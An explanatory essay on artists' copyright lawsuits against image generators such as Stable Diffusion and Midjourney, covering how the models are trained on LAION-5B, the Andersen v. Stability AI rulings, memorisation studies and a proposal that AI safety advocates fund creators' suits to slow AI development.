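# Artists' copyright lawsuits against image generators and the question of an alliance with AI safety advocates

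## How image generators are trained, and who the two groups were

An image generator is an AI model that produces pictures from a written description. Several good ones, including DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, reached the public in 2022. Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on pictures from the open web without asking the people who drew or photographed them, and many artists suspected that the rest of the industry had done the same. Starting in January 2023, illustrators and picture agencies sued some of the companies. Around the same time, people who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe had begun to discuss how to slow it down, and a few proposed backing the artists.

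The proposal concerned training data, the pictures, text or other material from which a model learns. A consent rule (any law, ruling or licence system that allows training on a work only if its owner has agreed) would protect artists and might also slow AI development.

### From a web page to model weights

Training starts from a list of captioned pictures, which for Stable Diffusion was LAION-5B, released by the non-profit LAION in March 2022. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes 5.85 billion pairs of a picture and a caption, 2.32 billion of them with English captions. Each entry gives the picture's web address rather than the picture itself, along with the caption, the picture's dimensions and some automatic scores, including an estimate of whether the picture carries a watermark.

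To build it, the LAION team searched the records of Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the public web since 2008, for images with "alt-text", the short description that web authors write for screen readers. About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the pictures. The team used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits a picture, to score every pair, and discarded the poor matches, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. The team did not keep the pictures, but published the list of links to them, with a free tool that lets anyone with ten machines download the whole collection in a week. Schuhmann and colleagues advised against using the raw dataset in any product, citing its biases and offensive content rather than copyright. One of their two sponsors was Stability AI, the British company that would soon release Stable Diffusion.

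Whoever trains a generator has to download the pictures again. Stable Diffusion's makers used parts of LAION-5B: the English portion, a set of 170 million high-resolution pictures, and a set of 120 million that another model had rated as attractive. What happens next follows a method that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, worked out in Munich and Heidelberg. A network called an autoencoder first squeezes each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, from which it can rebuild the picture with little visible loss. At a reduction factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The training program then adds random noise to the grid, sometimes a trace and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains. A second network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and the caption, and has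 to predict the noise. The program measures the error and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it, then moves on to the next picture. In symbols, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here ε is the noise that the program added, z_t is the compressed picture after t steps of noise, y is the caption, τ_θ is the component that turns the caption into numbers, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. The expression is the squared difference between the added noise and the predicted noise, averaged over many pictures and noise levels.

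A network that can remove noise from a picture, given a caption, can also start from pure noise and a caption that nobody has illustrated before. The finished model generates images this way, removing a little noise at a time, guided by the prompt, until a picture appears.

LAION copied pictures to score them. The developer copies them again to train the model, and the autoencoder produces a compressed version of each one. The developer then stores and distributes the model weights, which are the numbers the network has learned. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a judgment in a suit by the picture agency Getty Images, explains that the weights begin as random values and change slightly with each batch of pictures. The judge held that the model stores none of the works. In a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, she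 called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Getty had not argued otherwise, so the parties never disputed the point before her.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion produced watermarks like Getty's because of "memorisation and overfitting", according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. Memorisation means that a model can reproduce something from its training data, usually something that appeared there very often. A watermark that appears on a huge number of photographs is easy to memorise, so its reappearance proves little about whether the model can reproduce any single illustration. Baio (2022) found the same dependence on repetition in *Invasive Diffusion*. Stable Diffusion drew Mickey Mouse well, struggled with Garfield and Danny DeVito, and could not produce a likeness of Baio himself, although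 plenty of photographs of him were online. Most pictures probably have only a slight effect on the model's weights, while a few are stored in a form much closer to a copy.

### Copyright, fair use and the question of who has to speak up

Copyright protects expression, meaning the lines, colours and composition of a particular picture, but not ideas, subjects or style. An illustrator can stop a publisher from printing her picture of a dragon without a licence, but she cannot stop anyone from painting other dragons in her style. Imitation of style was a large part of what upset artists in 2022, so copyright was poorly suited to their complaints about the generators' output. It was better suited to complaints about training, for which developers had copied whole pictures.

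In the United States, people accused of copying usually claim fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Section 107 of the Copyright Act requires judges to weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the original work; how much of it was copied; and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, judges also ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose. No factor decides a case alone. Developers take entire creative works, often for profit, which helps the artist's case, but they reply that they extract patterns from pictures and do not republish them. The market factor is harder to apply, because a generator may take away an illustrator's commissions without producing a copy of anything she drew. No American court had applied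 the four factors to an image generator by the end of 2022. European countries use lists of narrower exceptions instead of fair use.

Under an opt-out system, developers may use any work until its owner objects, whereas an opt-in system requires the owner's permission first. LAION used an opt-out system. Schuhmann and colleagues state that they notified nobody. They inferred consent from each site's robots.txt, a small file in which the site's operator tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, and they offered a form for removal requests. This gives an illustrator little protection, because the site's operator controls robots.txt, and her work may be on a site that belongs to a gallery or a client, or a fan may have posted it without telling her. A removal request takes a link off LAION's list, but the picture stays on the web and the weights of any finished model don't change.

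Opt-in puts the burden of getting permission on the developer. Asking about every picture in LAION-5B separately, at one request per second, would take about 185 years, but the actual task would be easier because one owner may hold many pictures and an agency can license them in bulk. Getty launched its own generator in 2023 and trained it on its licensed library, according to the High Court of Justice. Still, a developer who needs each owner's consent will end up with fewer pictures than one who can use any picture unless its owner objects, and the idea of using a consent rule to slow AI depends on that difference.

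### Computing power, data and algorithms

Data is one of three inputs to AI progress, along with computing power and algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. Developers have improved models by using more data, more computing power and better algorithms, and they can to some extent substitute one input for another. The Munich method, for example, used a better algorithm to reduce the need for computing power. The strongest earlier diffusion models had needed between 150 and 1,000 days of work on a single graphics chip. Rombach and colleagues substantially reduced the computing power required by adding and removing the noise in the compressed grid instead of in the full picture.

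The inputs differ in who can restrict them and how easily. Governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, which few companies make. Published algorithms are much harder to restrict. Pictures and text used as data very often have an owner, and copyright gives that owner some right to object. Someone who wants to slow AI development might turn to data because the law is partly in place and copyright owners already have a motive to enforce it.

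The LAION paper gives an early hint of how much losing training data would slow developers down. Schuhmann and colleagues trained models of the CLIP type on 400 million pairs and on 2.32 billion pairs, using the same amount of computation. On a standard test of recognising what is in a photograph, the larger of their two architectures scored 73.9% with the smaller dataset and 75.4% with the bigger one. Nearly six times the data raised the score by one and a half percentage points. The test measured recognition, not image generation, and 400 million pairs is still a lot of data, so the result cannot show what would happen to a developer who lost almost everything. It does suggest that losing a large share of a very large dataset may hurt performance less than one would guess.

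### The artists

The first group was people who draw for a living: illustrators, concept artists (who design characters and settings for films and games) and others who depend on commissions. The technology affected them quickly. In September 2022, Sandberg recalled in *Reflective Equilibrium in a Turbulent Lake* (2022) that a year earlier the best programs had managed faces and cats or else produced distorted, surreal pictures. DALL·E 2 arrived in April 2022 and Stable Diffusion in August, with weights that anyone could download. By the time Sandberg wrote, a generated image had won a prize at a state art fair and artists were calling the technique "automated plagiarism".

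The name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish digital artist, had become one of the most frequent prompts in Stable Diffusion, according to York University's *Open-Source AI-Generated Art Raises Concerns Amongst Artists*. He thought at first that this was useful publicity, but changed his mind after searching on Google. Sandberg illustrated his post about the ethics of image generation with a picture he had prompted as a "Painting by Greg Rutkowski".

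Much of the worry was about money. An artist's op-ed in the Los Angeles Times on 21 December 2022, *Beware a world where artists are replaced by robots. It’s starting now*, pointed out that generators were already good enough for book covers and editorial illustration, the jobs that pay many illustrators' rent. It added that the generators did this work in minutes, for a few dollars or nothing.

Artists could check whether their work was in the data used to train Stable Diffusion, because LAION ran a public search page for its dataset. OpenAI never published the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, and Google didn't publish its collection of 6.6 billion. With those and other companies, artists mostly had to infer that their work had been used from how well a model could imitate it. Stability AI was easier to accuse because its training data was public, and it was among the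 defendants when three artists filed the class action *Andersen v. Stability AI* in January 2023.

### The safety advocates

The second group, AI safety advocates, feared that AI systems far more capable than those of 2022 might escape human control and cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Most had focused on the technical problem of making such systems safe. They seldom talked in public about trying to stop or delay the systems.

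On 22 December 2022, one day after the op-ed in Los Angeles, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay that marks the turn toward considering a slowdown. Grace (2022) wrote that among people worried about extinction, strategies for actively slowing AI had "historically been dismissed and ignored". People had told her that if careful countries and companies slowed down, reckless ones would win. They also said that the researchers who build AI were useful friends who would feel betrayed, that regulators would not understand what they were regulating, and that delay would gain a few years at best.

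Grace responds to the fear of a race with a small game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and one who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In that version, both always build. Grace then supposes a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if anyone builds. The expected losses are now 1 for a lone builder, 10 for a player who abstains while the other builds, 6 each for two builders, and nothing for two abstainers. Each player's best move is to do whatever the other does, so both can hold back if each expects the other to. Grace says the numbers are invented, but the game is enough to show her point that "someone else will build it" does not settle the matter.

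She also argued that restraint in developing technology is common, citing human cloning, nuclear energy, and the American ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of a strep A vaccine. She thought even a short delay would be valuable, because some of the world's eight billion people might do something useful with an extra year.

Two of her arguments are relevant to the artists, though she doesn't mention them. She wrote that even badly designed rules can slow a field, because obstructing it takes far less understanding than advancing it. She also wrote that safety advocates who worried about their friendships in the laboratories had forgotten that other people had a stake in AI and could act for themselves. But her list of possible methods, which runs from persuading researchers to reducing the supply of computing power, doesn't include copyright or training data. The essay credits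 its illustration to Midjourney. She guessed that slowing AI was a good idea, but mainly wanted people to think about it. The people she thanks include Matthew Barnett, who later argued against an alliance with the artists.

Some people in this circle sympathised with the artists. That winter, someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, posted *Some Thoughts on AI Art* on the forum LessWrong. The post argued that training on people's work without permission could be wrong even if it was legal, but it ranked the issue below unemployment, and unemployment below "the fate of the human race".

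By spring, discussion of slowing down AI had spread beyond the forums. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, a language model, for at least six months. Interviewers were soon asking Grace about it, as in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. The signatories wanted to hold back the most capable general-purpose systems, whereas the artists were suing over image generators.

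## The artists' position and Andersen v. Stability AI

Most of the artists who organised against image generators in late 2022 called for "consent, credit and compensation" rather than a ban. They wanted developers to ask before training on a picture, and to name and pay the artists whose pictures they had used. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist in San Francisco who has worked on Marvel films, argued for these demands in detail before a United States Senate subcommittee in July 2023. "I am not fundamentally opposed to Generative AI," Ortiz (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*. She objected that companies had built generators out of artists' work without asking, and that artists now had to compete with the result.

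The demands would affect developers very differently. If developers only had to pay, say through a fixed fee, they could go on using every picture on the web. Credit could mean publishing a list of the training data, which LAION had more or less done already, or tracing each generated picture back to the works behind it, which is much harder because training spreads a picture's influence across the model weights. Only a consent requirement would let artists refuse the use of their work. Anyone who hoped to slow AI development through the artists' cause therefore needed them to win on consent, and a settlement that brought them only money would not help much.

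### Why many artists wanted opt-in

Ortiz told the senators that opt-in was "the only way forward", mostly for practical reasons. Techniques for removing a picture's influence from a finished model, known as "unlearning", were expensive for small models and unworkable for the best ones, she wrote, so an artist who opts out after training gains nothing until the developer destroys the model and starts again. Artists also can't monitor the whole industry, because companies keep releasing and updating models and strangers repost pictures without telling anybody. An illustrator who wanted to object would have to find each company, work out whether her drawings were among its billions of pictures, and repeat this at the next release. Ortiz thought that companies with millions in funding should do this work, and pointed out that some of the people whose data they hold are not online.

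The point about unlearning is strong against an opt-out that comes after training, but weaker if developers must check for an objection, such as a machine-readable tag on the page, before they train. Artists would still have a problem when strangers repost their pictures without the tag.

The Concept Art Association, a group for artists in the entertainment industry on whose board Ortiz sat, had asked for much more than opt-in. *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*, its fundraising appeal of December 2022, proposed that models for visual work should train only on public-domain pictures or legally purchased stock photographs. Other artists could opt in, in return for an upfront sum and a royalty each time a generator used their work. The association also wanted companies to pay artists for past use, with a sum for every generation, and to remove artists' work from existing models by "algorithmic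 disgorgement", which in practice means destroying a model that a company built on data it should not have used. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had already used that remedy against the company Everalbum. The association also proposed a legal limit on the share of creative work that studios could hand to AI.

Stable Diffusion could not have continued under these terms, although the association described itself as "not anti-tech" and accepted that the technology was here to stay. Later campaigns asked for less drastic measures. The Graphic Artists Guild repeated the call for credit, consent and compensation in its "No Artists, No Art" campaign and favoured collective licensing, in which one organisation grants permission on behalf of many artists.

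### From ArtStation to the Senate

The protest became widely visible on ArtStation, a portfolio site where studios look for concept artists to hire. In December 2022, after AI-generated pictures appeared among the work the site promoted, artists filled their pages with copies of an image showing the letters "AI" behind a red prohibition sign. ArtStation declined to ban generated pictures but offered a "NoAI" tag that artists could use to tell developers not to train on their work. This opt-out protected artists only as far as developers chose to respect it.

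The Concept Art Association started its fundraiser the same month, to pay for a lobbyist in Washington. Combrinck (2025) reports in *Progress in the fight against unethical AI* that it raised more than $270,000 within months, and that activists in Europe founded their own lobby, the European Guild for Artificial Intelligence Regulation. The association eventually raised $285,560 from 5,191 donors, or about $55 each. Its first-year budget included $187,500 for the lobbyist and $3,000 for membership of the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group that also represents large media companies. Critics later held this membership against the association.

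By the autumn of 2023, the Concept Art Association said it had met with about a dozen members of Congress or their offices, the head of the Copyright Office and staff of the Federal Trade Commission. It took credit for a line about creators and copyright in the AI plan of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and for a clause that gave creators a place on an AI commission proposed by Representative Ted Lieu. The association had reason to claim this influence because it was a lobbying group reporting to its donors, and outsiders cannot easily check the claims. Its access to lawmakers is less doubtful. IPWatchdog's *Senate IP Subcommittee Mulls Federal Right of Publicity* (2023) reported that Ortiz was one of five witnesses at the Senate hearing on 12 July 2023, and that most of the senators who attended seemed to sympathise with the creators.

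Besides opt-in, Ortiz asked Congress to make developers disclose their training data and to give artists a right to sue in federal court for statutory damages, sums set by law that a plaintiff can claim without proving what she lost. She also wanted to close the "research to commercial" loophole. LAION had assembled its dataset for research, and companies then used it to build products. In her later answers, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz*, Ortiz (2023) wrote that AI companies should comply with the same laws as everyone else in the creative economy.

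She made two mistakes in her testimony. She wrote that a generative model cannot create anything it has not already seen, which is not true of diffusion models. To show how many jobs were at risk, she also compared a worldwide estimate of 300 million, by economists at Goldman Sachs, with the number of jobs in the United States and the European Union alone. These mistakes don't affect the argument for consent, which concerns what developers put into the model.

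She also warned the senators that "lawsuits may not be enough". By the time of the hearing, Ortiz had been suing for six months. The association later sought state legislation, and in 2025 it co-sponsored a Californian bill on disclosing copyrighted training data, according to *ARTISTS HAVE A BILL IN CA (AB-412) & WE NEED YOUR HELP!!!* (Igelsrud, 2025).

### The complaint and the "compressed copies"

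The cartoonist Sarah Andersen, the artist Kelly McKernan and Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt on 13 January 2023 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. DeviantArt is an art-sharing site that offered DreamUp, a generator built on Stable Diffusion. The suit is a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group, here the artists whose work the companies had used. Before it can proceed as a class action, the judge has to certify the class by finding that the members' claims are similar enough to decide together.

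Andersen, McKernan and Ortiz (2023), in *Class Action Complaint*, accused Stability AI of copying in two ways. They claimed that the company downloaded billions of copyrighted pictures to train its model, and that the finished model, which they called a "21st-century collage tool", still held those pictures as "compressed copies". The second claim has much wider consequences. If the model contains the pictures, then anyone who distributes it is distributing the artists' work, and every picture it generates derives from copies.

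Critics attacked this part of the complaint at once. TechnoLlama's *Artists file class action lawsuit against Stability AI* argued that a trained model contains no copies of its training data, because a model that did would be unmanageably large. Another critique, reposted by the AI Incident Database, put the size of Stable Diffusion at about 5 gigabytes. LAION-5B has 2.32 billion pictures with English captions, so each of them would get about two bytes. Two bytes can store a number up to 65,535, which is too little information to describe a drawing. The model therefore cannot hold all of its training pictures, though it may hold a few.

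Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the suit on 30 October 2023. Ortiz and McKernan lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works with the Copyright Office, which American law requires before an owner can sue. Andersen could continue only with the pictures she had registered, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit* explains. Only her claim against Stability AI for copying pictures to use in training remained.

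Orrick told the artists to clarify their theory of compressed copies rather than rejecting it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) reproduces this instruction. The artists had to say whether they meant that Stable Diffusion contained the pictures or that it contained mathematical instructions from which a program could reconstruct them, and they had to support either claim with facts. They also had to explain what each company had done. For their claim about the pictures that DreamUp produced, he required "substantial similarity" to a protected work, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Under this test, which is the usual one in copyright cases, the later picture must take protected expression from the earlier one. A picture that merely imitates an illustrator's manner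 will normally fail it.

The artists filed a new complaint on 29 November 2023, according to The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al. (3:23-cv-00201)*. Seven more artists joined, including Greg Rutkowski, whose name had been popular in prompts. According to JD Supra's *Andersen v. Stability AI*, they added Runway AI as a defendant because they believed it had helped to train Stable Diffusion, and they replaced their right of publicity claims with trademark claims. They now cited technical research on memorisation and quoted Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive of Stability AI, who had boasted of compressing 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file from which a user could "recreate" every one. His boast is poor evidence of how the model works, but it was awkward for Stability AI because the company denied storing copies.

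### What survived in August 2024

Orrick ruled on the new complaint on 12 August 2024. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. The ruling therefore determined which claims the artists may try to prove.

| Claim | Defendants | What the artists have to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
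| Direct infringement by training | Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney | They own registered works, and the company copied them to train a model | Goes ahead |
| Direct infringement by the model itself, or by distributing it | Runway, Midjourney, DeviantArt | The finished model contains protected parts of their works in some form | Goes ahead |
| Induced infringement | Stability AI, Runway | Users infringe when they run the model, and the company meant to encourage that | Goes ahead |
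| False endorsement and trade dress | Midjourney | Customers are likely to think that the artists approved of the product or were the source of its pictures | Goes ahead |
| Removal of copyright information | Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney | The company deliberately removed signatures or similar marks from identical copies, to help infringement | Dismissed for good |
| Unjust enrichment | All four | The company gained unfairly in a way that copyright law does not already cover | Dismissed, with one more attempt allowed |
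| Breach of contract | DeviantArt | The site broke a term of its agreement with members | Dismissed for good |

The claim about training is the simplest. The artists don't have to show that any generated picture looks like theirs, because the copying happened when the company downloaded the pictures and trained on them. Stability AI and Runway did not ask Orrick to dismiss this claim this time. Midjourney did, arguing that each artist should have to name the particular registered works Midjourney had trained on. Orrick thought this was too much to ask, given the size of the datasets and the artists' inability to inspect everything inside the products. The companies' main defence to this claim is fair use, which Orrick left undecided until there was evidence. Barry Sookman, a lawyer who analysed the ruling defendant by defendant, warned readers not to make too much of it, because artists need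 little to get past this stage and will need proof later.

Runway challenged the claim about the model itself, arguing that the artists had not identified any output substantially similar to one of their works. Orrick found ordinary copyright cases of little help because the artists claimed that the product used their pictures in its operation as well as in its training. He also did not think it mattered that a model could contain a picture only as mathematics, and cited a standard treatise's point that a film remains a film when stored on videotape. Getty did not dispute in London that the weights store none of the works, but the two sides in California disagree about this.

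If the artists can prove that the model contains their works, they can also pursue claims against companies that did not train it. DeviantArt had only offered its members DreamUp, a tool that ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which others had made. Its lawyers warned that holding it liable would also make infringers of the millions of people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion or similar software. Orrick let the claim against DeviantArt stand, though he noted that the evidence about version 1.4 might differ from the evidence about later versions.

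The theory of induced infringement comes from two Supreme Court decisions. In 1984 the Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders that people could use to copy films, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that Grokster, a file-sharing company, could be liable, because a company that takes active steps to promote infringement is responsible for its users' infringement. Stability AI compared itself to Sony. It could argue that most people who use Stable Diffusion type prompts unrelated to any particular artist. Judge Orrick found the comparison premature. The artists claimed that the model necessarily draws on copies of protected work whenever it runs, which would make infringement part of its design. Stability AI replied that any reproductions were a glitch, and Orrick left the dispute to be resolved on the evidence. Film studios have since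 tried a related argument. *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a judge in California seemed inclined to let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. argue that Midjourney encouraged its users to infringe.

The artists' trademark claims against Midjourney came as close as the law allows to suing over style. Midjourney's chief executive had published a list of about 4,700 artists to show what styles the product could produce, and five of the plaintiffs were on it. These five argued that the list implied that they endorsed Midjourney, and that each of them had a recognisable look that deserved protection as "trade dress", a product's distinctive appearance, such as the shape of a bottle. Rutkowski's was "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style". Orrick agreed that nobody can own gritty fantasy paintings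 in general and acknowledged that courts have almost always refused to protect an artist's style as a trademark. He let the claims continue because of the list, Midjourney's showcase of pictures made with the artists' names, and the allegation that Midjourney's use of CLIP worked as a database of their looks. These are probably the most fragile of the surviving claims.

The claim about copyright information might have been the most important one Orrick dismissed, because it concerned the watermarks and signatures that identify artists' work. A federal statute forbids removing such marks to help infringement. Orrick followed a colleague who had ruled, in a suit over GitHub's programming assistant, that the statute covers only identical copies, and the artists had not alleged that Stable Diffusion could reproduce any of their works exactly. A court in Texas has read the statute more broadly,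 and Orrick called the question unsettled. He dismissed the contract claim because he found nothing in DeviantArt's terms that stopped it from offering a product that someone else had trained on its members' pictures. The unjust enrichment claim failed because the complaint based it on the use of the artists' works, which copyright law already covers. The artists filed a further complaint on 31 October 2024.

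Since then the case has moved slowly, often at the artists' request. The next major step is summary judgment, at which a judge can decide a question without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. In February 2026 Orrick moved that hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, as the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. On 28 September 2026 he granted the artists another extension. The hearing on summary judgment and class certification is now due on 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Many web pages still give an outdated trial date of 8 September 2026. Judges in other cases have already ruled on fair use for language models trained on books, but the artists will have waited more than four and a half years for a hearing on the question in their suit.

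### How often a model reproduces its training pictures

Researchers can partly test whether a model contains pictures. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues picked the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, gave version 1.4 of the model their captions, and compared its output with the originals. They found 109 near-copies, or about one for every 3,200 pictures tested.

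Both sides in *Andersen* have used this study. The artists cited it to show that Stable Diffusion can store and reproduce a picture. DeviantArt's lawyers replied that even the most duplicated pictures rarely reappeared, so the model could not plausibly reproduce the plaintiffs' work. Orrick refused to settle the dispute without evidence, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California will have to revisit it. A single near-copy shows that weights can hold a picture. But the chance of reproducing a drawing that an illustrator posted once or twice is presumably far lower than one in 3,200, since Carlini's team started with the pictures most likely to be reproduced. However, the team counted only near-exact matches, and a court that looked for substantial similarity might find copies among the pictures the team did not count.

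In December 2022, a group at the University of Maryland and New York University led by Gowthami Somepalli used a looser test of resemblance and found that 1.88% of the pictures the model generated matched training pictures. Ortiz gave this figure to the Senate. It isn't comparable with Carlini's figure, which is a share of the training pictures. Somepalli's group searched only a small part of the training data, so the true share by its test was probably higher. Ortiz also repeated another artist's calculation about Lensa, a portrait app that used Stable Diffusion. With 25 million downloads and 50 pictures per user, 1.88% comes to 23.5 million possible near-copies. The artist cautioned that the rate might differ for portraits, and he was right to, because Lensa bases its pictures on photographs of its users.

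Later results fit the same pattern. In 2025 Tony Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on collections of different sizes and found that a model learns to make good new pictures well before it starts to reproduce the ones it was trained on. The larger the collection, the later the copying starts. With billions of pictures, copying should be rare except for pictures that occur many times in the collection, as famous ones do. In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film illustrator Reid Southen got Midjourney to produce almost exact frames from well-known films, sometimes with prompts that did not name the film. Ortiz had shown the senators a Midjourney picture that closely resembled "Afghan Girl", Steve McCurry's much-reproduced photograph.

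This evidence helps the owners of famous pictures more than it helps the plaintiffs. Andersen's comics have circulated widely, so she may be able to find one in the model. Most illustrators will not, so they have to rely on the claim about training, which depends on how the court decides fair use.

### Whether copyright helps artists or the companies that hire them

Film studios may gain the most from suing over the pictures in a model if theirs are the easiest to find there. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights organisation, and the novelist Cory Doctorow, who has worked with it for many years, argue more broadly that a right to control training would mostly benefit large companies, even if Congress wrote it for artists. Most artists sell their work to a few big publishers, studios and platforms. If artists gain a new right, these buyers can demand it in their standard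 contracts, and an artist who refuses will lose the job. Doctorow compares stronger copyright to extra lunch money for a child whom bullies rob every day. The foundation also expects that only the richest developers could afford to license enough material, which would leave the market to them. Doctorow would prefer artists to bargain through unions, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on studios' use of AI.

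The artists' experience gives this objection some support. Ortiz complained to the Senate about Firefly, a generator that Adobe promoted as commercially safe because it had trained on pictures from the company's stock library, among other sources. By her account, the photographers and illustrators who had contributed those pictures never got the chance to refuse. They still wouldn't get it under a consent rule that accepted a stock agency's permission. Nor would the artists behind much film work, because the studio normally owns the copyright. Ortiz and McKernan lost their copyright claims in 2023 because of the registration rule, but a company with a legal department can easily comply with it. In the authors' settlement with the AI company Anthropic, the estimated payment was about $3,000 per book, before fees and before rights holders divide the money, according to National Law Review's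 *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026).

Artists tied to the Concept Art Association reply that large corporations already profit from the present situation, because AI companies use artists' work without paying. They deny that they are doing the studios' bidding, and say that studios oppose many of the measures they are working on. They joined the Copyright Alliance, to which artists' unions also belong, because they needed to be where copyright was discussed, and they never claimed to support everything it stands for. They agree with Doctorow about contracts, and regard "work for hire", under which the client owns whatever the artist draws, as the real problem. The association has run sessions on how to negotiate such agreements. But they think people who live from one commission to the next depend on the little protection they have, and they resent being told to give it up by academics with salaries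 and grants.

This is a good answer to the accusation that the association serves the studios, but a weaker one to the point about bargaining power, since a class on contracts won't give a freelancer as much leverage as Disney. That objection applies mainly to artists who work for large clients. An illustrator who sells prints or takes private commissions often keeps her copyright, and an opt-in rule would give her a veto that no studio could take away. For someone who wants less training data, the rule's value depends on how copyright owners would use that veto. A company that holds a million pictures has a strong incentive to sell a licence, and the developer who buys it can train on all of them.

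## The case for an alliance

In September 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, proposed that people who feared an AI catastrophe should pay for creators' lawsuits. He had written the plan for a funder, and he posted a version without the project's details on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people who fund or work on AI safety debate how to use their money. Forum members had been discussing how to slow AI down for most of a year, and some doubted that outsiders would help, since they did not share the aim of preventing extinction. Ellen replied that outsiders were already restricting AI. He was in touch with artists, data workers, journalists and others who had their own reasons to oppose the companies, and he thought the artists mainly lacked money.

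### Using the laws that already exist

Most plans for slowing AI needed a new law or a treaty. Ellen preferred enforcing existing laws, because he thought companies were already breaking them. He said they had scraped the web so thoroughly to train general-purpose models that they had taken in copyrighted books and pictures, personal data and even images of child abuse. He called this "data laundering". If creators could stop it in court, they would not need legislatures to act or companies to agree.

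Ellen counted six class actions by creators in the United States. A prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a rough probability, gave a 24% chance that American copyright law would make generators trained on scraped art illegal in 2027. Ellen thought the odds were better in the European Union, where he believed nobody had yet sued. European law has a text and data mining exception, which allows automated copying for analysis under stated conditions. The 2019 directive that contains it keeps a 2001 rule that an exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. A generator that does an illustrator's commissions for a few dollars arguably does both. However, the directive lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, so Ellen went too far when he wrote that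 commercial mining was simply illegal in the Union. An artist would need either a valid reservation or a judge who read the older rule broadly.

He also distrusted laws that require officials to weigh the risks of AI, because companies supply much of the evidence and lobby over the terms. His examples were OpenAI's lobbying against a "high risk" label and Anthropic's policy of continuing to train models with more computing power and data as long as its own leaders judged the danger of a catastrophe low enough. In a lawsuit, he wrote, the most a company can do is try not to lose. The judge can decide whether the defendant harmed the plaintiff without settling whether AI might kill everyone.

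This is probably the most attractive part of the plan, but Ellen underrated what a defendant can do. Anthropic settled with the authors who sued it and carried on. A company can also wait, or lobby to change the statute its opponents rely on. One commenter offered to contribute if any of the suits had a chance of ending within six to twelve months. Ellen answered that a treaty would take longer. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty took from 1946 to 1968, even though the public could see photographs of the explosions. He may well be right about treaties, but the commenter was right to doubt that the lawsuits would end quickly. Three years after that exchange, the artists in *Andersen* are still nearly a year away from their hearing on fair use.

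Ellen meant the copyright suits as a template for others. Underpaid data workers could use employment law, people harmed by a product could use product safety law, and opponents of polluting data centres could use environmental law. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* describes groups with different worldviews restricting data, work, uses and hardware in parallel. Ellen's long-term list includes a ban on machines that learn more than one job and a ban on machines that take any data from people without their express consent, an opt-in rule far wider than anything the artists had asked for. A commenter on the original plan thought several of these measures were poorly targeted, because an AI that runs on nuclear power is no less dangerous than one that runs on coal. Ellen agreed about the power supply but said environmentalists would have many other objections to the hardware.

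He also had a political reason for starting with the artists. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 had drawn more than 30,000 signatures and much anger. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute as a sign of an "identity-based conflict" between people most concerned with AI's present social effects and people most concerned with the future risks of powerful systems. Researchers in the first group, usually called AI ethics, had supported the artists but had little money. Safety organisations had money, but Ellen complained that they had only watched. He suggested that these organisations fund creators without conditions. He didn't expect the two communities ever to like each other, but thought they might stop hampering each other's work. A commenter who broadly agreed with him was pessimistic about a one-sided peace offering. Ellen asked what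 safety advocates would be giving up if the suits also served their own aim.

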